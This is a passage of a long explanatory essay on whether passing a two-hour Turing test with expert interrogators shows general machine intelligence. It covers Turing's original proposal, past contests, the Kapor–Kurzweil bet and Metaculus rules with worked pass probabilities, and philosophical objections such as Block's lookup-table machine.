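# Long Turing tests with expert interrogators as evidence of general machine capability

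## What a long, expert Turing test is and where the idea came from

A Turing test is a text conversation in which a person tries to find out whether the hidden other party is a human being or a machine. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, as the "imitation game", to replace the question of whether machines can think. A long, expert Turing test is a much harder version in which the questioning lasts at least two hours and the interrogators know current artificial intelligence (AI) well, including how it tends to go wrong. Some forecasts treat passing such a test as the sign that machines have reached human-level intelligence in all areas, which many people call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Turing did not require long questioning or expert interrogators. These requirements were added later, largely in reaction to contests in which weak programs did too well.

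### The imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts with a guessing game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out from their typed answers which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asks what would happen if a machine took the man's place.

In the version people now call the Turing test, an interrogator, or judge, questions a machine and a human foil, a person who takes the test alongside the machine for comparison. *The Turing Test* (Copeland, 2000) describes the three roles. The interrogator may ask anything, however penetrating. The foil must help the interrogator. The machine may do whatever it can to make the interrogator err, so it may deny being a computer, or pause for a long time over a hard multiplication and then give a wrong answer. In a similar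 example from Turing's paper, an imagined player asked to add 34957 and 70764 waits about half a minute and answers 105621, which is 100 too low.

Typing keeps looks, touch and voice out of the game, as Turing intended. It also keeps out actions, so the hidden parties can boast as much as they like about their strength or courage, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations".

Turing's standard for success was whether the interrogator goes wrong as often with the machine as with a man pretending to be a woman. Copeland, introducing Turing's paper in a later edition, takes this as the scoring rule. If interrogators gave the wrong verdict in, for example, 40% of the man-and-woman games, a machine would have to fool them in 40% of its own. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, reviewed earlier experiments and found that they used other benchmarks,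 commonly 50%. The 50% benchmark applies to the win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. An interrogator who cannot tell the two apart and guesses will pick the machine half the time.

The test described so far has three parties. In a two-party test, the interrogator questions one hidden party and decides whether it is a human or a machine. Turing also mentioned this form in 1950 and compared it to the viva voce, the oral examination that shows whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that critics fault the two-party form for lacking a control. For example, a judge who always says "human" would pass every machine in a two-party test, but in a three-party test the same judge would have to identify one of the two hidden parties as the machine.

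### What Turing said about length and judges

The five-minute figure comes from a prediction in Turing's 1950 paper. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. This was a forecast of progress, though many people have since read it as the pass mark. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber makes this point in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), and adds that an interrogator who is right 70% of the time is doing much better than guessing, so Turing was predicting success at something much easier than the test itself.

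Turing returned to the subject in January 1952, in a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In the transcript, Turing and Braithwaite's *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a jury replaces the lone interrogator. The jury must judge "quite a number of times", sometimes with a real man at the other end, and the machine passes only if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jurors. Temtsin and colleagues point out a further condition, that the jurors "should not be expert" about machines. Presumably Turing feared that an expert would recognise a computer by quirks that have little to do with thinking.

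Turing had become far more cautious about when a machine might succeed. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that he now estimated it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with, in Newman's phrase, "no questions barred". The jurors could ask anything, and their questions, like a barrister's, did not have to be real questions.

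The two predictions concern different tests. Turing estimated that it would take fifty years for a machine to do well enough in a five-minute test that an average interrogator, though still right more often than not, would often be fooled. He expected it to take a century or more before a machine could deceive a large part of a jury under open questioning. The gap suggests that he already thought the terms of the questioning mattered a great deal, but he never specified how long a game should last, and he mentioned expertise only to exclude experts.

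### The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, was the first sustained attempt to run the Turing test. Hugh Loebner, a theatre-equipment manufacturer, established it. Shieber (1994), a referee at the first contest, describes it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. The organisers knew that no existing program could pass Turing's test, so they made it easier. Through a newspaper advertisement, they recruited ten judges with no special expertise in computer science. Each conversation had to keep to one topic, which the program's author picked in advance. The judges had to talk as they would to any stranger and could not use "trickery or guile". After the equipment broke down and press deadlines drew near, the organisers also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven.

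Five of the ten judges took the winning program for a human. Its author, Joseph Weintraub, had chosen "whimsical conversation" as the topic, so even the program's nonsense was on topic. Three judges took one of the human foils for a computer, at least one because the judge thought no human could know that much about Shakespeare. When Shieber later asked Weintraub how to unmask the program, he suggested typing gibberish and seeing whether the program repeated it word for word, but the rule against trickery did not allow this. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA had already used the program's technique in the 1960s, turning the user's own statements into questions to keep conversations going, and people who knew ELIZA could easily spot the Loebner entrants.

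Later contests dropped the single topic, and their rounds ranged from 5 to 25 minutes. According to Temtsin and colleagues, the best program each year won a bronze medal, a program that could fool half of the judges in a three-party test would win a silver medal and $25,000, and one that could also pass with a robotic body would win a gold medal and $100,000. Nobody ever won the silver or the gold.

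Outside the prize, the University of Reading announced in *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a program called Eugene Goostman had become the first to pass. At an event in London, 30 judges held five-minute sessions, each with a human and a machine at the same time, and 33% of the judges took Goostman for human. The university gave 30% as the pass mark, a figure it took from Turing's forecast. Goostman's persona was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave the judges an excuse for its odd English and the gaps in its knowledge. One judge at the event estimated for Shieber that a judge got only four or five exchanges with each party.

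In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil stood to win if the chatbot Goostman had passed, but he rejected the claim that it had in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* (2014). He argued that its child persona in effect restricted the conversation, and that five minutes with naive judges made deception likely. When he tried the program himself, he asked how many marbles are in a bowl that holds two after someone adds two more. Goostman replied "Not too many" and said it had forgotten the number. It also kept complaining that Kurzweil had not said where he lived after he had told it. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kapor answered "Not at all" when asked whether the claim settled the bet.

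*The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll*, another reply to the Reading announcement, proposed a much stricter test, which a machine would pass only if nobody could tell it from a real pen-pal over a lifetime. Kurzweil wanted a more practical version but still held that the Turing test, with the right rules, is the right way to assess human-level intelligence in a machine.

### How a language model replies

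Goostman matched keywords to stock answers, whereas the machines in a test today would be language models, which generate text one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again until the reply is complete. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram's description of the result as a "reasonable continuation" of the text so far, given what people have written on billions of web pages. Training adjusts a very large set of stored numbers, called parameters, which the model uses to compute the probabilities. Developers then train the model further so that the continuation takes the form of a useful answer. Many current models also write out some reasoning, unseen by the user, before they reply.

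In a Turing test, the text that the model works from begins with a persona prompt, which tells it what human character and style to adopt, followed by everything the interrogator and the model have written. An answer in the second hour can therefore draw on the whole of the first, as long as the conversation fits into the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. Goostman could not draw on earlier conversation in this way, as a few questions about where Kurzweil lived showed.

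### Long, informed and adversarial

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Rapaport cites, distinguishes "friendly conversation" from "aggressive probing". In the first, an ordinary person chats without particularly trying to catch anyone out. In the second, as Rapaport develops it, an AI expert runs a sophisticated experiment and knows which features of intelligence to look for. The forecasting site Metaculus based a question on the second kind, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), and defined each adjective.

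A test is long if judges question the machine for at least two consecutive hours. It is informed if the judges and the foils are experts on current AI and how it fails. Under the Metaculus definition that *AGI When?* reproduces, it is adversarial if the judges make a good-faith attempt to identify the machine and the foils make a good-faith attempt to show that they are human.

These conditions seem to address the weaknesses of the earlier contests. Two hours allow far more than four or five exchanges. Experts would have recognised ELIZA's methods, and a judge who is free to be devious can type gibberish. The demand on the foils matters as much, because a foil who answers lazily or plays at being a robot makes the machine's task easier. Temtsin and colleagues mention an online game, "Human or Not?", in which players could imitate a chatbot to mislead the other side. Two hours is also much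 longer than most of the recent language-model experiments they review, which allowed between 2 and 15 minutes.

Forecasters use such a test as a proxy for general capability and have little interest in impersonation itself. A driving test is also a proxy, since the examiner watches for less than an hour to judge how the candidate will drive for decades. According to *AGI When?*, the Turing test should be extremely difficult for a system without extensive knowledge of the world, mastery of language, common sense, skill at deception and the ability to reason at least as well as people do. The judges don't measure these abilities separately. They only decide whether they are talking to a human or a machine, and forecasters have to infer the abilities from that verdict.

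Such inferences can fail in either direction. A learner who has memorised the examiner's usual route may pass a driving test and still be dangerous on other roads, while a careful driver from abroad may fail because of a local rule. Turing called the second problem a very strong objection to his own test, since a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but do it so differently from a person that it lost the game. Copeland therefore treats success as arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary. A reader's comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post about a forecasting group's estimates, raises both problems for predicting economic impact. It says that people might still be able to tell an AI from a human long after the AI had transformed the economy, and that an AI that passed might change little because of regulation or because it cost more than human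 labour.

It is therefore necessary to ask whether passing a long, expert test shows that a machine has broad competence that lasts beyond the interview, and whether the machine lacks that competence if the judges identify it as a machine.

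## What the proposed rules require

What a pass would show depends on the rules of the test. Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor agreed on detailed rules for their bet in 2002. The forecaster Matthew Barnett later wrote the Metaculus definition of a long, informed, adversarial test, and a broader Metaculus question about general AI also includes a Turing test. All three sets of rules require two hours of questioning, but they differ on who the judges and foils are and how human the machine has to seem. A machine that would probably fail under one set of rules could easily pass under another.

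### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *By 2029 no computer*, set the stakes at $20,000, which will go to charity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation receives the money if Kapor wins, and the Kurzweil Foundation receives it if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules after consulting Kapor. The rules took months to negotiate, and Kurzweil later recalled that even "machine" and "human" were hard to define.

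Kurzweil and Kapor defined a human as a biological person, as people understood the term in 2001, who has not used a machine to enhance their intelligence. A neural implant or the use of an external computer would disqualify someone. The machine may use any technology except living humans and biological neurons, though it may emulate neurons in software. The definition of a human covers the judges as well as the foils, so a judge could not show a transcript to a language model and ask for its opinion. Kurzweil and Kapor presumably meant to rule out only help during the test, though the definition, read literally, might exclude anyone who has ever worked with a computer.

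A committee of three runs the test. Its members are Kurzweil or his delegate, Kapor or his delegate, and a third person those two choose. If they cannot agree, the Long Now Foundation appoints someone to represent a "middle ground" position. The committee uses its best judgment to pick three judges and three foils. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation.

Kurzweil, any committee member or the Foundation can call a session before the final one in 2029, and whoever calls it selects the computer. A session has at least three trials. In each trial, each of three judges interviews all four candidates, the machine and the three foils, by text message for two hours each. A trial would therefore take 24 hours of interviews, six of them with the machine, and a session would take at least 72 hours, at least 18 of them with the machine.

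Each interview has only two parties, but the judges compare all four candidates when they vote. A judge has to do two things:

- label each candidate as human or machine;
- rank the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).

The machine must pass both the vote and the ranking. It passes the vote if at least two of the three judges label it human. It passes the ranking if its median rank is equal to or better than that of at least two of the three foils.

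The median is the middle of the three ranks a candidate receives, so one hostile judge cannot make the machine fail on their own. Suppose the judges give the machine ranks of 1, 3 and 3 (median 3). They give the first foil 2, 1 and 4 (median 2), the second 3, 2 and 2 (median 2), and the third 4, 4 and 1 (median 4). The machine beats two of the foils and passes the ranking, although one judge thought it the least human of the four.

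The rules Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on are detailed, but surprisingly they do not require the judges to know anything about AI. In their essays on the bet, Kurzweil's argument depends on a "competent" judge and Kapor's on "a smart judge bent on exposing it". But the rules leave the choice of judges to the committee and refer it to Turing's 1950 paper on points they do not cover. That paper's only description of the judge's skill is "average".

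The rules also let the machine and the human foils invent their life histories. The machine needs this permission because it cannot pass by telling the truth about its origins. Extending it to the foils makes the judges' work harder, because a false statement about a home town could also come from a human. Inconsistencies in a candidate's story over the two hours still count against it, but an inventive foil may have as much trouble staying consistent as the machine, so a sensible foil would probably tell the truth.

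The rules do not specify how many of the three or more trials the machine has to pass. The conditions for a pass apply to a single trial. Kurzweil wins if a computer "passes the Turing Test" before the end of 2029, which could mean passing one trial, most of them or all of them.

### How good would the machine have to be?

An example shows how much this omission matters. If a fairly weak machine fools each judge 30% of the time, and the judges make their mistakes independently, it fools all three with probability 0.3³ = 0.027 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189. It therefore wins the vote in about 22% of trials (0.216). The chance that it loses three votes in a row is 0.784³, or about 0.48, so it has about a 52% chance of winning at least one vote in a session of three trials, even though any given judge will probably catch it.

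The ranking requirement lowers these odds. Suppose that a judge who identifies the machine ranks it last, and that a judge who mistakes it for a human is equally likely to put it in any of the other three places. The machine then has about a 12% chance of passing both the vote and the ranking in a single trial, and a 33% chance of doing so at least once in three trials.

The ranking requirement would also often fail a very good machine. If no judge can tell the machine from a human, its rank is a matter of luck. Ignoring ties, it is equally likely to finish first, second, third or fourth, and it needs to finish in the top two, so its probability of meeting the requirement is one half. Ties between medians raise this somewhat, because the machine only has to equal a foil. If the three judges rank the candidates at random and independently, the probability is exactly 9/16, or about 56%. If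 all three judges always produce the same order, ties cannot occur and the probability is exactly one half.

A perfect imitation of a human would therefore fail almost half of its trials, as would a real person who secretly took the machine's place. The ranking measures whether a candidate seems more human than most of the others, and half the humans in any group will not.

If each judge labels only the lowest-ranked candidate as a machine, the vote makes the test no harder for the perfect imitator. It would lose the vote only if two judges ranked it last, which would give it a median of 1. No other candidate could then have a median that low, so it would have failed the ranking anyway.

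The table gives the chance of passing a session of three trials under each reading of the rules.

| | One trial | At least one of three | At least two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine that fools each judge 30% of the time, vote only | 22% | 52% | 12% | 1% |
| Same machine, vote and ranking | 12% | 33% | 4% | under 1% |
| Machine that no judge can tell from a human, vote and ranking | 56% | 92% | 59% | 18% |

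If a machine has to pass only one of the three trials, the weak machine has a one-in-three chance of winning the bet for Kurzweil in a single session. If it has to pass all three, a perfect imitator will fail more than 80% of the time. Requiring two out of three nearly rules out a lucky pass by the weak machine, but the perfect imitator would still lose about four sessions in ten.

Extra sessions give a machine more chances to pass. The Foundation can refuse to hold more than two before the final one, but even those three sessions would include nine trials. If passing any one session were enough, the weak machine's chance of success would rise from 33% to about 70%.

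These figures hold only if the judges and the trials are independent. Real judges will not be, since they may know the same tricks or fall for the same ones. If the three judges always agreed, the weak machine would win the vote in 30% of trials instead of 22%. The trials may not be independent either. If the committee keeps the same judges for a whole session, a weakness that one judge finds in the first trial could expose the machine in the next two.

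### Barnett's definition

Barnett's question on Metaculus opened in July 2022, twenty years after the bet. It covers any trial, in any medium, in which a machine pretends to be human and the parties can use natural language. The bet seems to allow a break during the two hours, but Barnett's definition does not.

Barnett requires the foils to be experts, like the judges. This is unusual and probably useful, because someone who knows what language models get wrong can guess what a judge is looking for and provide it. In the bet, the foils only have to respond in as human a way as possible. Barnett also wants the judges and foils to understand that they share the job of defeating the machine and fail together if it passes.

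His pass mark is much lower than the bet's. The machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human foils. With five foils, each of those judges has to rate it as more human than only one person.

With three judges, "at least half" means at least two. If the judges cannot tell the machine from the five foils, each judge has a one-in-six chance of ranking it last and a five-in-six chance of ranking it above at least one foil. The probability that at least two judges rank it above a foil is 200/216, or about 93%. The same machine would pass a trial under the bet's rules about 56% of the time.

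The two sets of rules give closer results for a weak machine. If each judge has a 70% chance of ranking it below all five foils, it passes Barnett's test 22% of the time, the same rate as in the bet's vote. Barnett's test has no separate ranking condition to lower that rate, but its judges are experts, who would presumably catch such a machine more often.

The low pass mark means that a machine could pass while being noticeably less human than the foils. A judge guessing at random among six candidates would pick out the machine one time in six. A machine that each judge picked out half the time, three times as often as chance, would still pass half of its tests. Passing under Barnett's rule therefore shows only that the experts could not consistently tell the machine from a person on that occasion.

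The size of the panel also matters, and Barnett set no minimum. With two judges, the weak machine has to fool only one, and its chance of passing rises to 51%. With nine judges, it has to fool five, and its chance drops to 10%, while the machine that no judge can tell from a human passes 99% of the time. Barnett's rule therefore needs a large panel of experts to separate the two machines well.

### The two-hour clause in the general-AI question

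The older Metaculus definition, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* (2020), makes a two-hour adversarial Turing test one of four requirements for a single system. Participants in the test can send text, images and audio files, as in an ordinary messaging app. A question of the same name on Manifold, a site where people trade on forecasts, copies the criteria in full.

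The clause allows some of what Turing excluded by requiring typed answers. A judge could ask for a voice message, or for a photograph of a shoe balanced on a kettle. A human foil at home could take the photograph in a minute. A machine would have to generate one without visible mistakes, and then another from a different angle if the judge was suspicious. In this respect, the proposed test is harder for a machine than the one in the bet, which allows only text.

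The Metaculus rules are vaguer in other respects. The judges must ask interesting and difficult questions, "designed to advantage human participants", and try to unmask the machine, but they do not need to be experts on AI. The rules set no pass mark and no number of judges or foils. The system must be able to pass "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough if the Metaculus administrators consider the test well designed. One pass is weak evidence of reliability, as the figures for the bet show. A machine that wins one vote in five will produce a single demonstration fairly soon if its developers keep trying and report only the success.

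The question's three other requirements are less open to luck. The system must:

- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions;
- average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many fields, with no field below 75%;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

It must also be integrated enough to explain its reasoning or report on its progress while it does these things. The question's writer evidently did not want to rely on conversation alone. In *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng goes further and proposes that judges give the machine several days of work instead of trying to tell it from a human.

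The general-AI question can resolve without a Turing test, either on a confident and credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria or on a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. Barnett's question requires a credible published document showing that a machine passed a real test, but anyone can organise the test. For the bet, only the test arranged by the Long Now Foundation will count, according to *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a Manifold market on the outcome. A laboratory could therefore run and publish an excellent long test that settles Barnett's question but doesn't affect the bet.

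### What a committee would still have to decide

The bet's rules let the committee running the test choose the judges. It could appoint AI researchers, or it could appoint three intelligent people with no special knowledge and cite Turing in support. The same machine might pass with one panel and fail with the other. Barnett's definition avoids this choice but leaves a smaller one, because somebody would have to decide who counts as an expert on the failures of systems that change every few months.

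The choice of foils matters almost as much. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* uses a very strong foil, a human from the top 5% who can consult experts on various topics. Against such a foil, broad knowledge alone would not give a machine away, but gaps in its knowledge would. The bet's rules bar foils from using a computer to enhance their intelligence but do not mention consulting other people.

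The committee also has to write the instructions for the judges. It could tell them that exactly one of the four candidates is a machine. A judge who had to guess at random which one it was would then label the real machine human three times out of four. If the judges could label any number of candidates as machines, a suspicious judge might label all four that way, and even a perfect imitator would lose that judge's vote. Since the judges label the foils too, the committee would at least learn how often they mistake people for machines, although the rules don't use that figure.

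The rules also make the committee responsible for instructing the machine. For a language model, this raises the question of who writes the persona prompt. A general instruction to act human would mostly test the model itself, while a long prompt with a biography, a typing style and a list of likely traps would also test the skill of whoever wrote it. The committee might also have trouble finding a suitable machine. One trader commenting on *AGI When?* argued that no one will ever train an AI to lie as much as the test demands, so Kurzweil should lose under a literal reading of the rules. Another thought that one of the two men might concede without a test.

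Unless Kurzweil and Kapor agree to change the rules, the committee would also have to decide how many of the three trials the computer must pass. The two men can change the rules only if they find them inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent. Each has a seat on the committee, and Kurzweil's side has reason to argue that one trial is enough, and Kapor's that all three are needed. If neither gives way, the third member may in effect decide the bet before the test begins.

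## The case that hours of expert questioning force general competence

People who treat a long Turing test as a sign of general ability reason that the judge may ask about anything, so the machine has to be ready for any question. If the judge is an expert with two hours, they argue, the only practical way to be ready is to have broad competence.

### From the oral examination to the quick probe

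Turing's comparison with the viva voce already contains this argument. In the sample examination in his 1950 paper, the candidate has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests a winter's day, which does scan, and the candidate objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Each question follows from the last answer, so a candidate who had memorised a commentary on the sonnet would soon struggle. Rapaport offers the defence of a doctoral dissertation as a modern equivalent. Turing evidently saw conversation as a way to test other skills too, since he also let an interrogator set a small chess problem, which the hidden party solves after a pause of 15 seconds.

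Dennett (2004), in *Can Machines Think?*, first published in 1985, called the idea behind this the quick-probe assumption, which is that nothing could win the imitation game without also being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. He illustrates it with a test for great cities. A city counts as great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat quenelles de brochet à la Nantua (pike dumplings in a crayfish sauce) for lunch. These things are signs of a great city rather than what makes it great. A city that can offer all of them on any given day almost certainly has good libraries, schools and theatres as well, so the visitor doesn't need to inspect those.

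A single sentence can also serve as a probe. Dennett borrows an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which a committee denies a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence. Most readers take "they" to mean the group. If "advocated" is changed to "feared", most take it to mean the committee. Grammar allows both readings, so a reader needs to know something about committees and demonstrators to choose between them. Current language models resolve such sentences easily, so an expert judge today would need harder ones.

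Dennett thinks that people underestimate the test by orders of magnitude because they imagine polite small talk and forget that the judge can ask off-the-wall questions. For the same reason, he thinks only the unrestricted test is of theoretical interest. *Turing's Brainchild*, his later introduction to Turing's paper, compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which settles whether the ball went in.

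Kurzweil makes a similar argument in his 2002 essay on why he expected to win the bet. He credits Turing with the insight that written language can represent human-level thinking. He argues that a competent judge can ask about general knowledge, current events or the candidate's own history and feelings, and can quickly touch on all of human knowledge by jumping between subjects. He concludes that a machine would need human-level intelligence to pass. He expected such a machine by 2029 because he thought that computers would match the brain's processing power and that researchers would learn the brain's methods by scanning it. Language models became fluent without brain scans, but his claim about what a pass would show does not depend on how developers build the machine.

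Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, adapt the argument to language models. They accept that convincing language no longer proves much, but argue that a well-designed test now depends on the abilities fluent language used to indicate, such as reasoning, abstraction and adaptability. They suggest longer interviews, expert judges, strong incentives for judges and foils, and foils who are also experts, such as professional programmers. Judges could also ask for real work, such as a website, a presentation or an online order. If a machine remained indistinguishable from a person through many long and varied interactions, Rahimov et al. would count this as robust evidence of human-level intelligence, "albeit, in the virtual world". The games in their own experiment lasted two and five minutes, which is far too short to test this claim.

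A calculation shows why supporters want the test to last hours. Suppose a machine makes a revealing mistake on one question in twenty, and the judge needs only one such mistake to identify it. The machine has a 77% chance of getting through five questions, about as many as Goostman's judges could ask. In two hours, at one question a minute, it has to get through 120, and its chance drops to about 1 in 470. To have an even chance, it could make only about one revealing mistake in every 170 questions. Real judges will forgive some mistakes, because people make them too, but a long test still exposes weaknesses that a short one would usually miss.

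### Every text benchmark is inside the test

A judge in a long Turing test can pose any problem that fits into text, including those in the text benchmarks, or standard problem sets, that researchers use to compare models. If the foils can usually solve a certain kind of problem and the machine cannot, a judge who poses a few such problems will probably identify the machine. A machine that passes against judges who are free to do this must therefore be able to solve whatever text problems the foils can solve.

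One example is ARC-AGI-2, a collection of puzzles made of coloured squares. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The grids measure at most 30 by 30 squares, so a patient judge could type them out as numbers. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the puzzles in March 2025, the best models solved only a few per cent of them, although at least two people had solved each one. Less than a year later, Google announced that its Gemini 3 Deep Think model had solved about 85%. A judge probably can no longer rely on these puzzles to expose a machine.

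This does not refute the containment argument, since the judge can switch to whatever current machines still find hard, but it shows why the argument depends on informed judges. A judge with a list of the tricks that worked in early 2025 would unknowingly give a much easier test.

The argument is weaker than it appears because it depends on the foils. Suppose a judge asks for a proof of a difficult theorem in topology. Most foils would reply that they have no idea, and a machine can say the same whether or not it could produce the proof. A question can expose a machine's ignorance only if the foil would be expected to know the answer. With ordinary foils, a pass therefore shows something like ordinary competence across many subjects, not the ability to do the work of a chemist or a tax lawyer.

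Rahimov and colleagues suggest using expert foils, which would raise this ceiling. If the judge knows that the human candidate is a professional programmer, a machine can no longer claim not to know programming. Barnett's rules have this effect only for AI, because they don't require foils to be experts in anything else. A panel of foils from ten professions would make the test far more demanding, but each foil could still be ignorant about the other nine professions, and a machine could claim the same gaps.

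The judge also has limited time. Two hours is enough for only twelve puzzles that each take a person ten minutes. The judge can draw questions from any benchmark but can ask only a tiny fraction of them, and has to infer how the machine would do on the rest. Supporters can reply that the machine has to be prepared for all of them, because the judge's selection is not known in advance. The general-AI question on Metaculus avoids the problem by testing exam knowledge and programming separately, on far more questions than an interview could hold.

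### Block's lookup-table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass such a test without any intelligence. Two people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is enormous but finite. Block supposes that a very large team lists them all and keeps those in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the team gives that party a definite personality, such as that of Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha.

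The machine stores this list and does nothing but search it. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge responds, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth. It repeats this until the hour is over. Block also describes a tree version, in which the programmers store only one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point.

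Block concludes that this lookup-table machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who seems brilliant at chess only because he plays two grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves on to the other.

Hard questions don't help the judge here, because someone on the team has already answered them. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. The table therefore has to store the timing of each reply as well as the words, and if it does, the pauses need not reveal the machine. A longer test doesn't help either, since the team could prepare in the same way for a two-hour test, or one of any other fixed length.

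Block was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. One conceivable counterexample refutes a definition, so his lookup-table machine only has to be logically possible. Forecasters, however, care about what a machine can do, and within its hour this one could do any work that Aunt Bertha could do by text. An employer might not care whether it thinks. For forecasters' purposes, its weakness is that its competence ends abruptly when the stored conversations run out. McDermott notes that Block's argument therefore needs a time limit fixed in advance, and that it also needs judges who cannot compare notes, because two judges might notice that they were getting replies from the same table.

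McDermott doubts that the machine would lack intelligence. Programmers often make software faster by working out results in advance and storing them. Someone with a computer model of a mind could in principle do this to the whole model, until it became one gigantic table. Nobody would have to invent any of the replies. McDermott argues that anyone who would call the original model intelligent should call the table intelligent too, although the table has a shorter life.

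Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, traces the dispute to two views of intelligence. One treats it like a cold, which a child can fake by coughing and groaning because actually having a cold requires a germ. The other treats it like fluency in Italian. If Pietro has talked for an hour in perfect Italian, it is silly to suggest that he is only pretending to be fluent. General capability, the subject of the forecasts, seems much closer to fluency, since a machine that reliably does something can do it. But an hour of good Italian is no evidence that Pietro can cook, and a long Turing test may similarly fail to show general capability.

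### How large the table would have to be

Most people's reaction to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Descartes argued similarly in 1637 that a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for every situation, and that no machine could hold enough of them to act as people can by using reason. Dennett says that writing out every intelligible English conversation of under a thousand words, like building a stainless-steel ladder to the moon, is possible in principle but not in fact.

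The lookup table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Suppose the judge has only 1,000 sensible messages to choose from at each turn. After four messages there are 1,000⁴, or 10¹², possible histories, and the table must hold a reply for each. At 100 bytes per reply, that comes to 100 terabytes, which fits on a few shelves of disks. After 27 messages, the histories outnumber the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. After 120 messages, one a minute for two hours, there are 10³⁶⁰ histories.

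The figure of 1,000 favors the machine, because the table's builders would have to group everything a judge might say into 1,000 kinds and find one reply that suited every message of each kind. Block quotes the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If only 10¹⁵ of those make sense and an hour's test contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings of sentences.

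In reply, Block repeats that logical possibility is enough for his argument. He adds that physics might permit the machine if matter somewhere in the universe is infinitely divisible, because a head-sized box could then store any amount of information. Shieber answers that current physics excludes this. According to the holographic principle, the surface area of a region limits how much information it can hold, however finely matter divides.

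Block also suggests making the table smaller, for example by restricting the judge to the 850 words of Basic English. This helps only in short conversations. Even if the judge had only two options for each word, the number of possible histories would pass 10²⁰⁰ after about 665 words, and 120 six-word messages contain 720.

Block's most practical suggestion is a hybrid that combines a small number of stored conversations with a "bag of tricks" like ELIZA's. It would make mistakes that the lookup-table machine never makes, but it might still do as well as most people, who get bored, misread questions and wander off the subject. Block supposes that some would spend the whole test complaining about it. Goostman was roughly such a machine, and it fooled a third of its judges. But the hybrid depends on human foils who also complain or wander off the subject. Barnett requires expert foils, and a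 candidate that did this for two hours would stand out among them.

### The test as an interactive proof

A table covering every conversation would be too large to store. But the judge sees only one conversation, and even a small machine could store that one if its builders knew it in advance. Shieber therefore needs a way to infer, from the replies the judge has seen, how the machine would have answered other questions. He uses the interactive proof, a method that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced to computer science in 1985.

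In an interactive proof, a prover convinces a verifier of a claim by answering unpredictable questions. Suppose the prover claims that two large networks of points and lines are different, rather than the same network drawn in two ways. The verifier secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its points and asks which network it came from. If the networks differ, a capable prover can always tell, but if they are the same, the prover has to guess and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. The chance of error shrinks with every round but never reaches zero, so the verifier doesn't get a proof in the ordinary sense.

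Shieber uses a dartboard to show how this applies to a general ability. Someone throws darts at random at a board that is partly red. Three red hits in four throws are weak evidence of the red area's size, because a board that is only half red would produce at least three hits 31% of the time. If 75 of 100 darts land in the red, the red area is almost certainly larger than half the board. Shieber's formula puts the chance of being misled after k darts below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 darts and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

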